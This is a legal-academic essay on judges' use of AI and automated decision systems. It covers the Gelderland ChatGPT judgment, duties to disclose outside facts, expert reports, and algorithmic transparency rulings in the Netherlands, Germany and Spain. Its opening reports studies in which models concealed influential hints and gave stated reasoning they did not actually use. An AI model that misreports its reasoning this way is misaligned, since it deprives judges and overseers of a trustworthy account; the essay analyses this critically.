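Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran one such test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detailed reasoning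 was not a sign that the model had disclosed the hint.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same problem without planting hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models to compare two things in both directions, such as whether place A lies south of place B and then whether B lies south of A. Some models gave the same answer to both questions, with a plausible argument each time, although at least one answer had to be wrong. The researchers found this rationalisation in 13 percent of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

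A simple sum shows the gap between the two kinds of reasons. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model estimated the rough size of the answer along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the results. When asked how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. That method justifies the answer, but the model had not used it.

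None of these experiments involved a court file, and all three used models from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages are not error rates for a court system in late 2026. The same Claude model also produced very different results in the first two studies, which shows how much depends on the test. A model may rarely rationalise when answering ordinary questions, yet its stated reasons may still conceal an influence that somebody has introduced. Litigation resembles the second situation because each side fills the file with assertions designed to influence the reader. A lawyer's claim that "leading commentators agree" is fairly similar to the hint about the professor.

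If a judge decides the outcome before using the system, its text can report her grounds only if she has supplied them. Otherwise, it is only a justification for the outcome. If the system proposes the outcome, its reasons may look like an account of how it reached that outcome, but the judge cannot rely on them as one. She has to test the proposal against the file and the law, as she would test a lawyer's brief.

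### Judges who decide first and clerks who draft

Defenders of machine drafting can answer that human judges do much the same. On many courts, the judges vote and one of them then writes the reasons, sometimes for a result she opposed. Judges sitting alone often know the outcome before they work out the argument. Judges also don't reliably report what influenced them. In the war crimes case that Posner and Saran gave to GPT-4o, none of the human judges mentioned the sympathy that had plainly swayed them.

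This answer defeats any rule that reasons must faithfully record the judge's thinking. No court could enforce such a rule against human judges, and it would be odd to invent one for software. Who writes the reasons still matters, however, because a judge who finds while writing that her reasons do not hold can change the result. Writing also commits her, since the tenant next door can hold her to what she wrote about cold flats. Both effects are weaker if she only approves a draft, but they do not disappear if she reads it critically.

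The comparison with clerks is closer. In Dutch district courts, for example, judicial assistants commonly attend the hearing, help discuss the case and write the first draft, as Nina Holvast documented in *In the Shadow of the Judge* (2017). Nobody concludes that the judgment is therefore the assistant's. *Iancu* supports the same view, and a judge who gives a model the instructions they would give a clerk can reasonably ask why the law should treat the two drafts differently.

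Unlike a language model, the clerk was present. A good clerk also tells the judge when the reasons will not work, for example because the landlord's second objection has no answer or the email carries a different date. A language model can find the same problems, and a current one may find more of them, but a system designed to write reasons for a given outcome will usually do so without raising them. A court could have the system list the objections it found hardest to answer, or draft the opposite judgment as well, so that the judge sees how easily the text could have supported the other outcome. No ruling requires this, but it would show the judge some of the difficulties she now meets when she writes the reasons herself, and it would help counter automation bias.

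Carnat cites a 2024 study of judges in Shenzhen, China, which found that they used such a tool in a fairly stable sequence. The judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning based on it, and the judge revises that reasoning to produce the final judgment. This is drafting use, but the draft can still lead the judge to correct her decision if she keeps it open while revising. If she treats it as settled, she is only editing the reasoning.

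### The rent dispute with identical text

The first version of the rent dispute is an example of drafting use. The judge hears both sides and reads the file. She finds that the tenant reported the fault by email on 3 January, and she sets the reduction at 10 percent because the kitchen and bathroom stayed warm. She enters these points, and the system drafts two pages of reasons from them. She checks the pages against the file and signs.

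In the second version, which is an example of deciding use, the system goes through the file before the judge has formed a view. It proposes that the tenant owes €300 and attaches the same two pages, word for word. She reads them, finds them convincing and signs.

Rules about the content of reasons cannot distinguish the two judgments. Both answer the landlord's objection about notice, fit the case as Spanish law requires, and contain the assessment of particular evidence that the Austrian court found lacking in the formulaic asylum judgments.

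*Cerovšek* looks more promising because it concerns the reasons that persuaded the judge. It clearly favours the first version, in which the two pages set out her own grounds, but it does not clearly condemn the second. If the draft convinced her, the two pages contain what persuaded her. They would then describe her thinking more accurately than the same pages produced for a judge who had typed in only "10 percent" and never had any of those grounds in mind. In the second version, though, she never had to find grounds for herself. The Court values a judge's awareness that she must justify her decision, but it has not held that Article 6 requires her to find the grounds herself.

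The rules on who may judge, above all the judicial monopoly and the right to the lawful judge, do distinguish the versions, because they concern where the figure of €300 came from. The German approach to search warrants suggests that a court might accept the second judgment if the judge had examined the file on her own responsibility and was genuinely prepared to reach a different figure. The court would presume that she had done so unless something concrete indicated otherwise. If she read only the two pages, the decision was not hers in the sense those rules require, even though she signed it and even if €300 was correct.

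The landlord would need evidence from outside the judgment to prove this, such as a record of what the judge entered and whether she opened the file before the proposal arrived. Copied text used to leave traces, like the reference to Syria in the Iraqi soldier's case, but a language model would probably have corrected the country.

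## When a judge takes facts from an AI system

In the best-known Dutch case, the judge's use of AI is clear from the judgment, which mentions ChatGPT by name. The Gelderland District Court gave the judgment on 7 June 2024 (ECLI:NL:RBGEL:2024:3636) in a dispute between two neighbours. According to Practice Source's *Dutch Judge’s Use of ChatGPT Prompts Outrage, Disbelief in the Netherlands*, one neighbour added a floor to their house, which left the other's rooftop solar panels permanently in the shade. The owner of the panels demanded compensation, arguing that they had become 77 percent less profitable.

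When a judge uses a language model only to word the reasons, the facts should still come from the file. In this case, ChatGPT supplied some of the facts.

### The solar panels in Gelderland

To estimate the owner's loss, a court has to know how much less electricity the panels produce, what that electricity is worth and how many more years the panels would have worked. Van Duin and Rietveld report in *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter* (2025) that the judge estimated the damage "partly with the help of ChatGPT". The chatbot helped the judge determine the average lifespan of solar panels, the average price of a kilowatt-hour and whether damaged insulation material was still usable, which the judge found it was not. The judgment does not give the version of ChatGPT, the judge's prompt or any other source the judge checked. ChatGPT could not then search the internet, so its answers came only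 from patterns in its training text.

Small differences in such figures can greatly change the damages. Suppose the shade reduces an owner's solar output by 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, with ten years of use left, the loss is €3,000. If the panels would have lasted five years longer, the loss is €4,500. With ten years left but a price of 20 cents, it is €2,000. The word "partly" leaves open how far ChatGPT's answers determined the figures in the real case.

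It is also unclear whether the neighbours could comment on the answers before the judgment. Van Duin and Rietveld report no opportunity to comment and discuss one only as a hypothetical.

### Common knowledge and the right to respond

Dutch civil procedure leaves the facts largely to the parties. As Beekhof and de Kluiver explain, Article 149 of the Code of Civil Procedure forbids judges to add facts, and Article 24 limits the decision to the facts on which a party has based its claim or defence. Judges may still use general rules of experience and facts of common knowledge, even if no party has raised them. A fact is common knowledge if any normally educated person knows it or can find it in generally accessible sources without much research. But the Supreme Court held in 2008 that a fact does not become common knowledge merely because a public source contains it.

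Of the three findings, the electricity price comes closest to common knowledge. Anyone can look up a national average, although the owner's loss depends on their own contract. The lifespan of solar panels is more doubtful because it varies with their type and age. Whether a particular piece of damaged insulation can be reused is not common knowledge, because someone has to inspect it. The legal commentator Ernste concluded that the information from ChatGPT was not common knowledge, and van Duin and Rietveld agree.

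A judge who relies on facts beyond common knowledge must let the parties respond. Article 19 of the code gives them the right to comment on everything that comes to the judge's attention. The Supreme Court applied this principle to facts that judges had gathered themselves in two rulings, one in 2011, known to lawyers as the "googling judge" case, and another in 2019. Consulting a language model is closely analogous, though neither ruling concerned one. If the Gelderland judge never gave the neighbours a chance to comment on ChatGPT's answers, the judgment very probably breached their right to be heard.

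Commentators disagree about whether a chance to respond would have been enough. Van Duin and Rietveld cite Ernste, as well as Janssen and Ortolani, for the view that a judge may use such output if the parties have been able to debate it. Ernste would treat it much like information from newspapers, the land register or Google Maps. There is also a practical argument for this position, since an expert may cost more than the shaded panels are worth and Dutch judges have wide discretion to estimate damages. If the judge openly names ChatGPT, the losing party can also challenge its use, which they could not do if the judge used it secretly.

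Van Duin and Rietveld reply that the discretion to estimate damages covers uncertainty, such as what would have happened without the new floor, but not fact-finding as such. They also reject the comparison with Google, because a search engine leads to a page that the parties can read and criticise, while a chatbot's answer is a statistical prediction without a source. In their view, asking the neighbours to comment on that answer would amount to asking them about an arbitrary sum. They consider chatbots unsuitable for fact-finding "by definition".

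This goes too far in one respect, because a chance to comment would have had some value: the neighbour could have answered a bare figure with the manufacturer's data sheet. Many current systems also search the web and link to what they find. Van Duin and Rietveld rightly object that the answer still isn't an original source, but a judge who opens the link and relies on the linked page is no longer relying on the answer. Their criticism remains strong where the judge has only the chatbot's answer, as seems to have happened in Gelderland.

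A judge can also add facts without meaning to. Beekhof and de Kluiver describe a dispute over a defective car in which the file shows that the buyer took it to a garage several times and phoned the seller for advice. A language model's summary of the file may include a statement that the buyer complained to the seller in time, because buyers in such cases usually do. If neither party has said so and the judge adopts the statement, the judge has based the decision on a fact from outside the dispute. Similarly, a timeline in the rent dispute could contain a notice that the tenant never gave.

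Beekhof and de Kluiver add that AI output can influence how a judge reads the file even if the judgment never relies on it. They see a tension with the right to be heard here too. This concern is hard to turn into a rule, because a newspaper article about greedy landlords can also influence a judge, and no court discloses everything its judges have read. A duty to disclose is easier to apply to facts the decision depends on.

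### The German duty to disclose outside knowledge

In Germany this duty follows from Article 103(1) of the Basic Law. A court may base its decision only on facts and evidence that the parties could comment on, including what the judge knows from elsewhere. Section 291 of the Code of Civil Procedure exempts the parties from proving facts that are obvious to the court, either because they are generally known or because the judge learned them in official work. But the Federal Constitutional Court has long required courts to tell the parties before using such facts. In 2022 the Federal Court of Justice applied the same principle to facts from the internet. A court may omit this notice only if the parties already have the fact in mind and know that it matters.

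German law is therefore stricter than Dutch law on one point. Even if the lifespan of solar panels were generally known, a German judge would normally have to mention the figure before using it. A judge who wants to answer a technical question without an expert must also warn the parties and show that she has the necessary expertise, and she cannot show this if she has only asked a chatbot.

These rules do not mention AI, but they apply to any outside knowledge, so they need little adaptation. A figure without its source would hardly be an adequate warning. If the judge says that she will assume a lifespan of 25 years, the parties can offer other figures, but they cannot criticise her source unless she names it.

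Article 6 also requires that the parties be able to comment on all evidence meant to influence the decision. In *Krčmář and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the Czech Constitutional Court had collected documents itself and relied on them without showing them to the applicants.

### Expert reports as the closest comparison

Courts regularly appoint experts, so they already have rules for answers that a judge could not have worked out alone. The Munich Higher Regional Court applied those rules strictly on 8 January 2026, in a case that did not involve AI (OLG München's *Zurückverweisung aufgrund fehlerhafter Tatsachenfeststellung* (2026)).

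A wealthy woman with a long-standing mental illness gave a friend €200,000 in four transfers in the summer of 2018. Her guardian sued to get the money back, arguing that the woman had lacked legal capacity, but the woman told the court that her friend should keep it. The first court-appointed expert had to withdraw because of apparent bias. A second expert concluded that the woman had lacked capacity, and the trial court ordered the friend to repay everything. The court wrote that it found the expert's explanations convincing and adopted them.

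On appeal, the presiding judge noticed that an important medical report was missing from the file. The second expert had obtained it on his own initiative, and neither the parties nor the trial court had seen it. One of its two signatories was the expert who had withdrawn.

The Munich court set the judgment aside and ordered a new trial. It held that a judge must question an expert report critically, form her own opinion and be able to follow every step the expert took to reach the conclusion. The trial judge could not have done this without the medical records, whatever the judgment said. The court also found a breach of the right to be heard, because the friend had not known which records the expert was using and could not challenge his conclusions without them. It left open whether an expert who gathers records independently always breaches that right.

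A judge who copies a lifespan from ChatGPT is in a worse position than the Munich trial judge, since there may be no records to request. Taken literally, the requirement to follow the entire path would rule out both opaque language models and human experts, whose thinking nobody can trace either. The court wanted the documents and the reasoning that connected them to the result. An AI system that links each statement to a readable source could come close to providing both, although the reasoning it displays may not be how it reached the answer.

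A chatbot's answer lacks the safeguards that come with an expert's report. The parties can object to an expert for bias, as the friend did successfully, and can question the expert at a hearing. The expert is personally responsible for the report and may be liable for serious mistakes. A judge should therefore rely on a chatbot's answer less readily than on an expert's report.

If an expert uses AI, that personal responsibility can also disappear from the report. On 10 November 2025 the Darmstadt Regional Court refused to pay an oral surgeon who had billed €2,374.50 for a report (19 O 527/16). Heise online's *Court cancels fee* explains why the judges were convinced that AI had written substantial parts of it. The surgeon named himself, with his full address, as the recipient of the court's order. Almost all the sentences were main clauses with similar openings, and one half-sentence looked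 like a leftover instruction to a chatbot. He had apparently not examined the claimant, and he mentioned an accident that had never happened.

The court held that he had breached his duty to do the work personally and that the report was unusable. Experts may use digital tools but must disclose them. Monotonous sentences are weak evidence of AI use because many people write them, but the missing examination and the invented accident would have been serious defects in any report. The order was not final in June 2026, according to DIHK's *Handreichung an öffentlich bestellte und vereidigte Sachverständige zur Nutzung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026), a guide for court experts from the German chambers of commerce.

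### A test for parties that the Gelderland judgment would fail

A Dutch court has since set out what it expects of a party that relies on ChatGPT. A company called AIH sued another, UMS, for payment and won in full. UMS had argued that a business plan was deficient and submitted a ChatGPT analysis to prove it. According to VATupdate's *Judge dismisses ChatGPT analysis as evidence of breach of contract* (2026), the judge disregarded the analysis because UMS's lawyer had not supplied the prompt, had not explained the "temperature" setting and admitted that ChatGPT had analysed an incomplete draft instead of the final plan.

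The source text matters most of the three, because an analysis of the wrong document proves nothing about the right one. The prompt matters nearly as much, since a user who asks for the weaknesses of a plan will get a list of weaknesses. Temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words, is a less useful test. A low temperature makes answers more uniform, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time, and people who use the ordinary ChatGPT website cannot see the setting.

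In judgments from 2024 and 2025 cited by Beekhof and de Kluiver, other Dutch courts gave AI output little or no weight because nobody could verify it. Better documentation can change the result. In a domain-name dispute at the World Intellectual Property Organization (D2025-5203), the complainant submitted ChatGPT's answer about the history of the term "payshap" along with the prompt. According to IE-Forum's *AI en domeinnaamgeschillen*, the panel treated this material, together with search results limited by place and period, as the kind of evidence it would expect. The panel's approach does not bind state courts.

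The ruling against UMS concerns how well a party must support its case. A judge has no case to prove, so the ruling does not bind judges in their own research. Article 21 of the Dutch code, which requires complete and truthful statements of the relevant facts, also applies only to parties. Beekhof and de Kluiver think that a party who copies AI output without checking it can breach this duty even without intending to mislead.

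The reason for the test, however, applies at least as strongly to judges. The court and the other side cannot assess an answer if they do not know the question or the material the answer is based on. AIH could attack the ChatGPT analysis before the court decided, but parties may first learn of a judge's research from the judgment. They can then respond only through an appeal or a hearing complaint, if either is available. The Gelderland judgment gave no prompt and identified no source text. A court applying the test from the UMS case would have disregarded the same answers if one of the neighbours had submitted them in that form.

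### Steps towards lawful use

No court in the four countries is known to have set out a procedure for judges to take facts from an AI system. The Dutch and German rules on outside knowledge suggest the following steps. The fourth step is based on the DIHK guide's recommendation that experts disclose the same details.

1. The judge first asks the parties. Dutch judges can put questions at the hearing or, under Article 22 of the code, order a party to explain a statement or produce documents. This keeps the facts within the dispute.
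2. If she still wants to use AI, she chooses a system that her court's rules allow for this purpose, which may exclude commercial chatbots and, in the Netherlands, also excludes RechtspraakGPT.
3. She traces the answer to a source that people can read, checks that the source supports it and relies on the source. If she finds none, she drops the answer. If the question needs expertise that she lacks, she appoints an expert.
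4. She records the system and version, the date, the prompt, the material she entered, the answer and her checks.
5. Before deciding, she gives both parties the fact, its source and this record, explains what she intends to use the fact for, and allows them enough time to reply.
6. In the judgment she states the source, answers any serious objections and explains why she accepts the fact.

The fifth step has to come before the judgment. Van Duin and Rietveld recount that a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in his ruling. Readers could see what he had asked, but disclosure in the ruling does not let the parties correct a mistake before it affects the outcome.

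Van Duin and Rietveld doubt that a workable protocol can cover everything responsible use requires. If it cannot, they write, courts should for now do without generative AI entirely. Courts would often lose little by doing without it for fact-finding. The Gelderland judge could have asked the owner for the panels' data sheet and an electricity bill, and had someone inspect the insulation.

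## What must be disclosed about an automated decision

A judge who takes a figure from a chatbot can show the parties the prompt and the answer. When a program calculates the result of a case, there is more to show, because the result depends on data, rules and code that the parties never see. No court in the four countries is known to have ruled on how much it must disclose about its own software. Courts have ruled several times on what public authorities must disclose about the programs they use to grant permits, value homes, fine drivers and award discounts.

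In most of these cases the authority was also the opponent in court, so the argument usually started from the principle of equality of arms. The European Court of Human Rights applied it in *Dombo Beheer v. the Netherlands* (1993), a dispute between a company and its bank about what their representatives had agreed when the two met alone. The Dutch courts heard the bank's representative as a witness but not the company's, and the Court found that this put the company at a substantial disadvantage. An authority that knows how its program works has a similar advantage over a citizen who does not.

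### Dutch permits, home values and fraud profiles

Dutch livestock farms give off ammonia, and the nitrogen in it damages protected nature areas. Between 2015 and 2019, a farmer who wanted to expand could get a permit under a national nitrogen programme, which relied on software called AERIUS. One part of AERIUS calculated how much nitrogen a farm would deposit on a site. Another part predicted how far deposits would fall anyway, which determined how much room there was for new permits.

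Opponents of several farm permits challenged them before the Council of State, the highest Dutch court in such matters. Anyone could use the software on a public website, where 190 factsheets explained its results. In its ruling of 17 May 2017, the Council nevertheless found gaps in the information provided. *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019) lists ten of them. For example, nobody could tell how the ministers had arrived at the percentage of farms they expected to close. The ministers had also exempted projects that deposit less than 0.05 mol of nitrogen per hectare a year, but the calculations behind that threshold were missing.

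The Council wrote that, for people affected by such a permit, the decision comes out of a "black box". It required the ministers to publish their choices, data and assumptions fully, in time and without waiting for a request. The material had to be in a form that outsiders could check, or have an expert check, and then contest with reasons. Otherwise the parties would be in unequal positions and the judge could not review the permits. The Council ordered the ministers to fill the gaps but did not ask for the source code. The nitrogen programme collapsed in 2019 because it conflicted with EU nature protection law, not because of the software.

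The Council had developed this duty in noise cases. In 2015 opponents of a ring road in Groningen could not check the noise calculations because the report left out the model's coordinates. The minister replied that they could have made an appointment with the roads agency to look at the data. The Council rejected this argument and held that an authority must attach the data to its report, put them online if they are too bulky, or at least state in the report where people can inspect them. The minister had done none of this, so the decision breached the general duty to prepare decisions carefully. Benhadi therefore sees the AERIUS ruling as a continuation of existing case law.

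The tax chamber of the Dutch Supreme Court adopted the Council's reasoning on 17 August 2018 (ECLI:NL:HR:2018:1316). Dutch municipalities value every home each year, and several taxes depend on the result. Many municipalities use models that estimate these values from the sale prices of comparable homes. An owner who thinks the value is too high needs to know which sales the model used and how it corrected for differences such as a smaller garden. The Supreme Court held that if a decision results wholly or partly from an automated process and the person affected wants to check it, the authority must make the choices, data and assumptions behind it transparent and verifiable.

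The ministers responsible for AERIUS had to publish their material to everyone without being asked, whereas a municipality has to answer an individual taxpayer. The Supreme Court linked this duty to the authority's ordinary obligation to hand over all documents relevant to the case, including electronic ones. If the municipality does not comply, the court may draw whatever conclusions it sees fit. The municipality must also prove that its valuation is not too high, which is hard with a model it cannot explain. Five years later, Kastelein (2023), in *Van black box naar glass box*, was still looking for ways to make these valuations easier to understand.

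Sometimes an authority cannot explain an input because nobody can. *ECLI:NL:PHR:2023:1012* (2023), an opinion by an advocate general at the Parket bij de Hoge Raad, discusses the deduction for ageing when property is valued at replacement cost. The deduction depends on an assumed residual value for the building. The advocate general suggested that policymakers look for a verifiable way to derive that value from market data and, if there is none, perhaps set it at zero. This would make the valuation cruder but allow any owner to check it.

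The third Dutch case concerned the System Risk Indication, or SyRI, which linked records from different government bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit, allowance or tax fraud. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, partly because it feared that people would adapt their behaviour to them. Civil society groups challenged the legislation, and on 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court found in *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* that it violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the Convention.

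One of the court's main objections to SyRI was that outsiders could not see how it worked or verify it. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) highlights the court's point that citizens could neither anticipate the intrusion into their private lives nor guard against it. The court declared the legislation non-binding, which removed the state's legal basis for SyRI, but it did not order the state to publish the model.

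Article 8 protects people earlier than a fair-trial right does, because it applies as soon as the state processes their data, whether or not a case follows. But it is less suited to forcing disclosure. The state may interfere with private life if the interference is proportionate, and it could try to meet that test while keeping a model secret, for example by having the model independently inspected. The judgment therefore gives little guidance on what a party to a lawsuit must receive.

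### German speed cameras

German courts treat readings from approved speed cameras as a "standardised measurement procedure". The national metrology institute approves each device type, a calibration office checks each unit, and trained staff operate it. If these requirements are met, the judge can rely on the reading, minus a tolerance, unless the driver points to a concrete sign of error. But a driver usually needs the measurement data to find such a sign.

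In a case before Saarland's Constitutional Court, a laser device called TraffiStar S 350 had measured a driver's speed but had not kept the raw data from which its software calculated the figure. On 5 July 2019 the court held that his conviction violated his right to a fair trial and an effective defence under the state's constitution. The court said that a person must be able to question and check the facts behind a conviction, even if the fine is small, and that the state may not simply tell him that everything is in order. Courts in Saarland therefore could not use readings from a device that did not keep the data needed to check them. Courts in most other German states did not follow this ruling.

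The Federal Constitutional Court ruled more narrowly on 12 November 2020. The authority had refused to give the driver its measurement data because they were not part of the case file. The court derived a right of access from the right to a fair trial in the Basic Law, provided that the driver asks in time and the information relates to the charge and is potentially relevant to his defence. He may look for errors where a judge would see no reason to. The court set the conviction aside but did not object to the standardised procedure.

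In June 2023 the same court declined to extend this right to data that a device had never stored. The complaint had not shown why the constitution should require authorities to use cameras that store raw data. Equality of arms entitles the driver to what the authority has, and the authority did not have the data either. Because the court refused to take up the complaint, its decision carries less weight than a ruling on the merits. The decision also did not overturn the Saarland judgment, which rests on Saarland's own constitution.

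The federal court was concerned with equality of arms, which depends on how information is distributed between the parties. An authority can therefore satisfy it by knowing as little as the driver, and the authority with the poorest records has the least to disclose. The Saarland court asked whether anybody could verify the reading, so under its approach it is worse if the authority lacks the data too. That approach also gives authorities a reason to buy devices that keep records.

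### The Spanish ruling on source code

The program BOSCO determines who receives the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households in Spain. The electricity supplier enters the applicant's details, and the program checks them against official databases. It reports that the applicant meets the requirements, does not meet them, or cannot be checked. The supplier must follow the result. When the answer is no, the program gives no reasons, and the applicant cannot get them from it.

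Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, asked for the source code in September 2018. The transparency authority granted it a functional analysis, which describes what the program does, and a set of test cases, which show how the program should respond to typical applicants. Two courts then refused it the code. In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* of 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) annulled the refusal and ordered the government to hand over the code.

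Civio had not applied for a discount itself, so it relied on the right of access to public information in Article 105(b) of the Constitution, which anyone may use without giving a reason. The government had argued that BOSCO was only a tool within an administrative procedure. If an applicant challenged a refusal, a judge could still compare the refusal with the law, whatever the program did.

The Tribunal Supremo found that, in practice, nobody in the administration examined the application and the supplier merely passed on the result. An authority must give reasons for its decisions, and where a program decides, the reasons are in the parameters that its designers wrote into the code. The functional analysis could not replace the code because nobody could use it to verify exactly whether the program followed the legal requirements. An error in such a program also affects everyone in the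 same position. Civio said it had already found two errors: the program turned down widows and asked large families for a consent that the rules did not require.

The government's two main objections were copyright and security. The court accepted that the code is protected by copyright but gave that objection little weight, because the state had created the program for a public purpose and did not need to recover an investment on the market. As safeguards, the government could forbid Civio to distribute the code or make it sign an undertaking to use it only for a limited purpose.

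Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had warned that publishing any program's code makes its weaknesses more serious. The court replied that this objection applies to every program, so accepting it would end access to code altogether. Outside scrutiny can also uncover weaknesses early, and Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. This answer is persuasive in principle but leaves a real risk, because BOSCO is connected to records on disability and gender-based violence. The court thought the government had not described the danger specifically enough.

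The judgment is, as Civio (2025) called it, a giant step towards algorithmic transparency, but it does not make source code public in general. The court held that transparency *may* sometimes require access to the code, and it stressed that BOSCO decides on a social right, gives no reasons and has no independent supervisor. The balance could differ for a program that a private company wrote, or for one whose results an official examines and explains.

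### Source code, rules and data, or an explanation

Suppose BOSCO wrongly turns down a widow. What she can discover depends on what the authorities give her.

| She receives | She can discover | She cannot discover |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of her own case | That the program used the wrong income or put her in the wrong category | Whether other widows have the same problem |
| The rules and data | That the ministry's rules depart from the law, or that the data are out of date | Whether the program follows the written rules |
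| The source code | That the programmers left out or mistranslated a rule | Which data the program used for her |

The Dutch courts required disclosure of the rules and data, and the German courts required disclosure of the measurement data. Only the Spanish court required disclosure of the source code. EU law mostly provides for explanations in individual cases, through a right to an explanation of a credit score and another right to explanation in the AI Act.

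More technical disclosure is not always more useful. The widow would probably learn most from an explanation and her own data, which she could compare with her pension statement. Few people can read source code, and Biber quotes an Italian court's 2019 observation that automated decisions require technical and statistical skills as well as legal ones. The code is most useful to an organisation such as Civio, which can hire someone to look for errors that affect thousands of people.

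But disclosing the data without the program can mislead. Benhadi describes a Dutch noise case from 2014 in which somebody had entered a correction that the rules did not allow for short peaks of noise. The program ignored the correction, so the result was unaffected, but anyone who saw only the input would have concluded that the result was wrong.

An explanation that the authority writes afterwards may describe how the program should have reached the result rather than how it did. An explanation is therefore reliable only if someone can check it against the rules and the data. This is usually possible for a program that applies fixed rules, because an expert can work through the widow's figures by hand and see whether the answer is the same.

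### Whether courts owe the same for their own tools

All of these duties fall on an authority that has to defend its conduct before a judge. A court is not a party to the cases it decides, so equality of arms is hard to apply to it. In *Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997), a Swiss cantonal court sent the Federal Court comments on an appeal, and neither party saw them. The European Court of Human Rights found no breach of equality of arms, because both parties were in the same position, but it found the proceedings unfair because neither had a chance to respond to the comments.

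The same reasoning would apply if a program suggested to the judge in the rent dispute that the tenant owes €300. The landlord and the tenant would know equally little about the suggestion, so any complaint would have to rest on the right to be heard. The test under that right is whether the program's output influenced the decision, regardless of who else knew about it.

Equality of arms could still matter in two situations. One is a criminal trial in which the prosecution, but not the defence, knows how the court's software works, perhaps because the same ministry supplies both the court and the prosecution. The other is a case in which only one party is in court all the time. An airline that has faced the same program in thousands of passenger claims can learn which excuses it accepts and word its defences accordingly, using knowledge that a passenger with a single claim lacks. No court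 has ruled on either situation, but the airline's advantage looks substantial in the sense of *Dombo Beheer*, and publishing the program's rules would remove most of it.

There is a serious argument against transferring the duties at all. Judges deliberate in secret, and nobody can demand their notes or a clerk's memo. They answer for the judgment by giving reasons, which the parties can attack on appeal. If the reasons are sound, it should not matter whether the judge first consulted a commentary, asked a colleague or ran a program. The Spanish government said something similar about BOSCO, that a decision's legality depends on the law and not on the tool.

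The Tribunal Supremo rejected that argument for a program whose users simply passed on its results. The argument is better when a judge has examined the question herself, because her own reasoning then stands between the program and the judgment. So the duty to disclose should depend on how the judge uses the tool:

- For a calculation, such as maintenance worked out with a fixed-rule program, the parties need the inputs and the steps. The judge can print both, and this is little more than an ordinary duty to show how she arrived at a sum.
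- In research use, the parties should see a summary or timeline of the file if the judge relies on it instead of the documents. The landlord would notice at once if the timeline contained a notice she never received.
- In drafting use, the case for disclosing the tool's workings is weakest, provided that the judge has decided on her own grounds and entered them.
- In deciding use, assuming that the law allows it at all, the AERIUS duty fits almost word for word. The parties need the choices, data and assumptions behind the proposed outcome, and they need them before the judgment.

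These are inferences, since no court has applied the AERIUS duty to a judge. One reason to apply it strictly when a court uses a program to decide cases is that there may be nobody left to check the result. De Poorter and Goossens argue in *Effectieve rechtsbescherming bij algoritmische besluitvorming in het bestuursrecht* that substantive review by a court becomes essential when officials have less control over what their algorithms decide. If a court's own program makes a mistake and no appeal is open, the parties have only until the judgment to find it.

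The BOSCO judgment helps parties to court cases less than its wording suggests. Spain's transparency law covers the General Council of the Judiciary only in its administrative activities, so a litigant could hardly use it to see how a judge reached a decision. A foundation such as Civio might have more success asking a ministry for the code of software it supplies to the courts. The ministry could then invoke the law's exceptions, one of which protects the equality of the parties in court proceedings. Copyright would also be a stronger objection than it was in BOSCO if a company had written the program for sale.

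### Why language models strain the test

The Spanish court could order the release of BOSCO's code because the code was meant to translate the law into instructions. A programmer can compare those instructions one by one with the legal requirements for the discount. A language model's code describes how to run the model, but the model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical values set during training. No line of the code corresponds to the rule on rent reductions, so the landlord could receive the code and all the values and still not learn why the model proposed 10 percent.

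The AERIUS formula of choices, data and assumptions works somewhat better. A court can disclose which model it chose, what standing instructions it gave, and which documents from the file it supplied. Where the software looks up judgments and passes them to the model, as in most of the German projects, the court can list those too. This would often be enough to catch a practical mistake, such as a missing email or an outdated judgment. But the model also draws on its training data, and even a complete copy of that data would help little, because nobody could trace the 10 percent back to particular texts.

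Under the Groningen ruling, an expert should be able to check and reproduce the calculation. This is difficult with a language model, because it can give different answers to the same question and its supplier can change or withdraw the version that a court used. Reproducing a result would require at least a record of the version, the settings and the exact input. If the court keeps no such record, the parties have no right to the missing data under the German federal approach of 2023, whereas under the Saarland approach the court could not use the output at all.

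The Saarland approach suits court software better. The federal court could leave the driver without raw data partly because the metrology institute had approved the camera and the calibration office had checked it. Speed has a true value, and a tester can check a camera against it by driving past with a reference instrument on board. Testers can find out how often a court's language model agrees with judges, misquotes a document or changes its answer when only the parties' names change, but they cannot calibrate it, because no instrument measures the proper rent reduction for a cold flat. Approval would therefore be a weaker reason for judges to presume the model's proposals correct unless a party showed a concrete error.

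Language models seem to do best at explaining individual cases, because they can explain any outcome in legal language. In the SyRI judgment, the Hague court was sceptical that algorithms could do this. It quoted the Council of State's advisory division, whose opinion Biber reproduces, as saying that some algorithms predict the outcome of court cases fairly accurately, but not on the merits, so they cannot justify their predictions in a legally sound way. That was true of the prediction systems of the time. A current language model can write a sound justification, but that justification may not be what produced the result, so the landlord cannot treat it as disclosure of how the program works.

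The Council of State (Raad van State) study *Digitalisering wetgeving en bestuursrechtspraak* examines whether existing administrative law is enough to review decisions shaped by algorithms. For language models, access to the running system may be more useful than any document about it. AERIUS already offered similar access, since anyone could enter a farm on the website and see the result. If the landlord could run the court's model on the same file without the email of 3 January, she could see whether the proposal depended on that email. She could also swap the descriptions of landlord and tenant to look for bias. Because the model's answers can vary even when the file stays the same, she would have to repeat each test many times.

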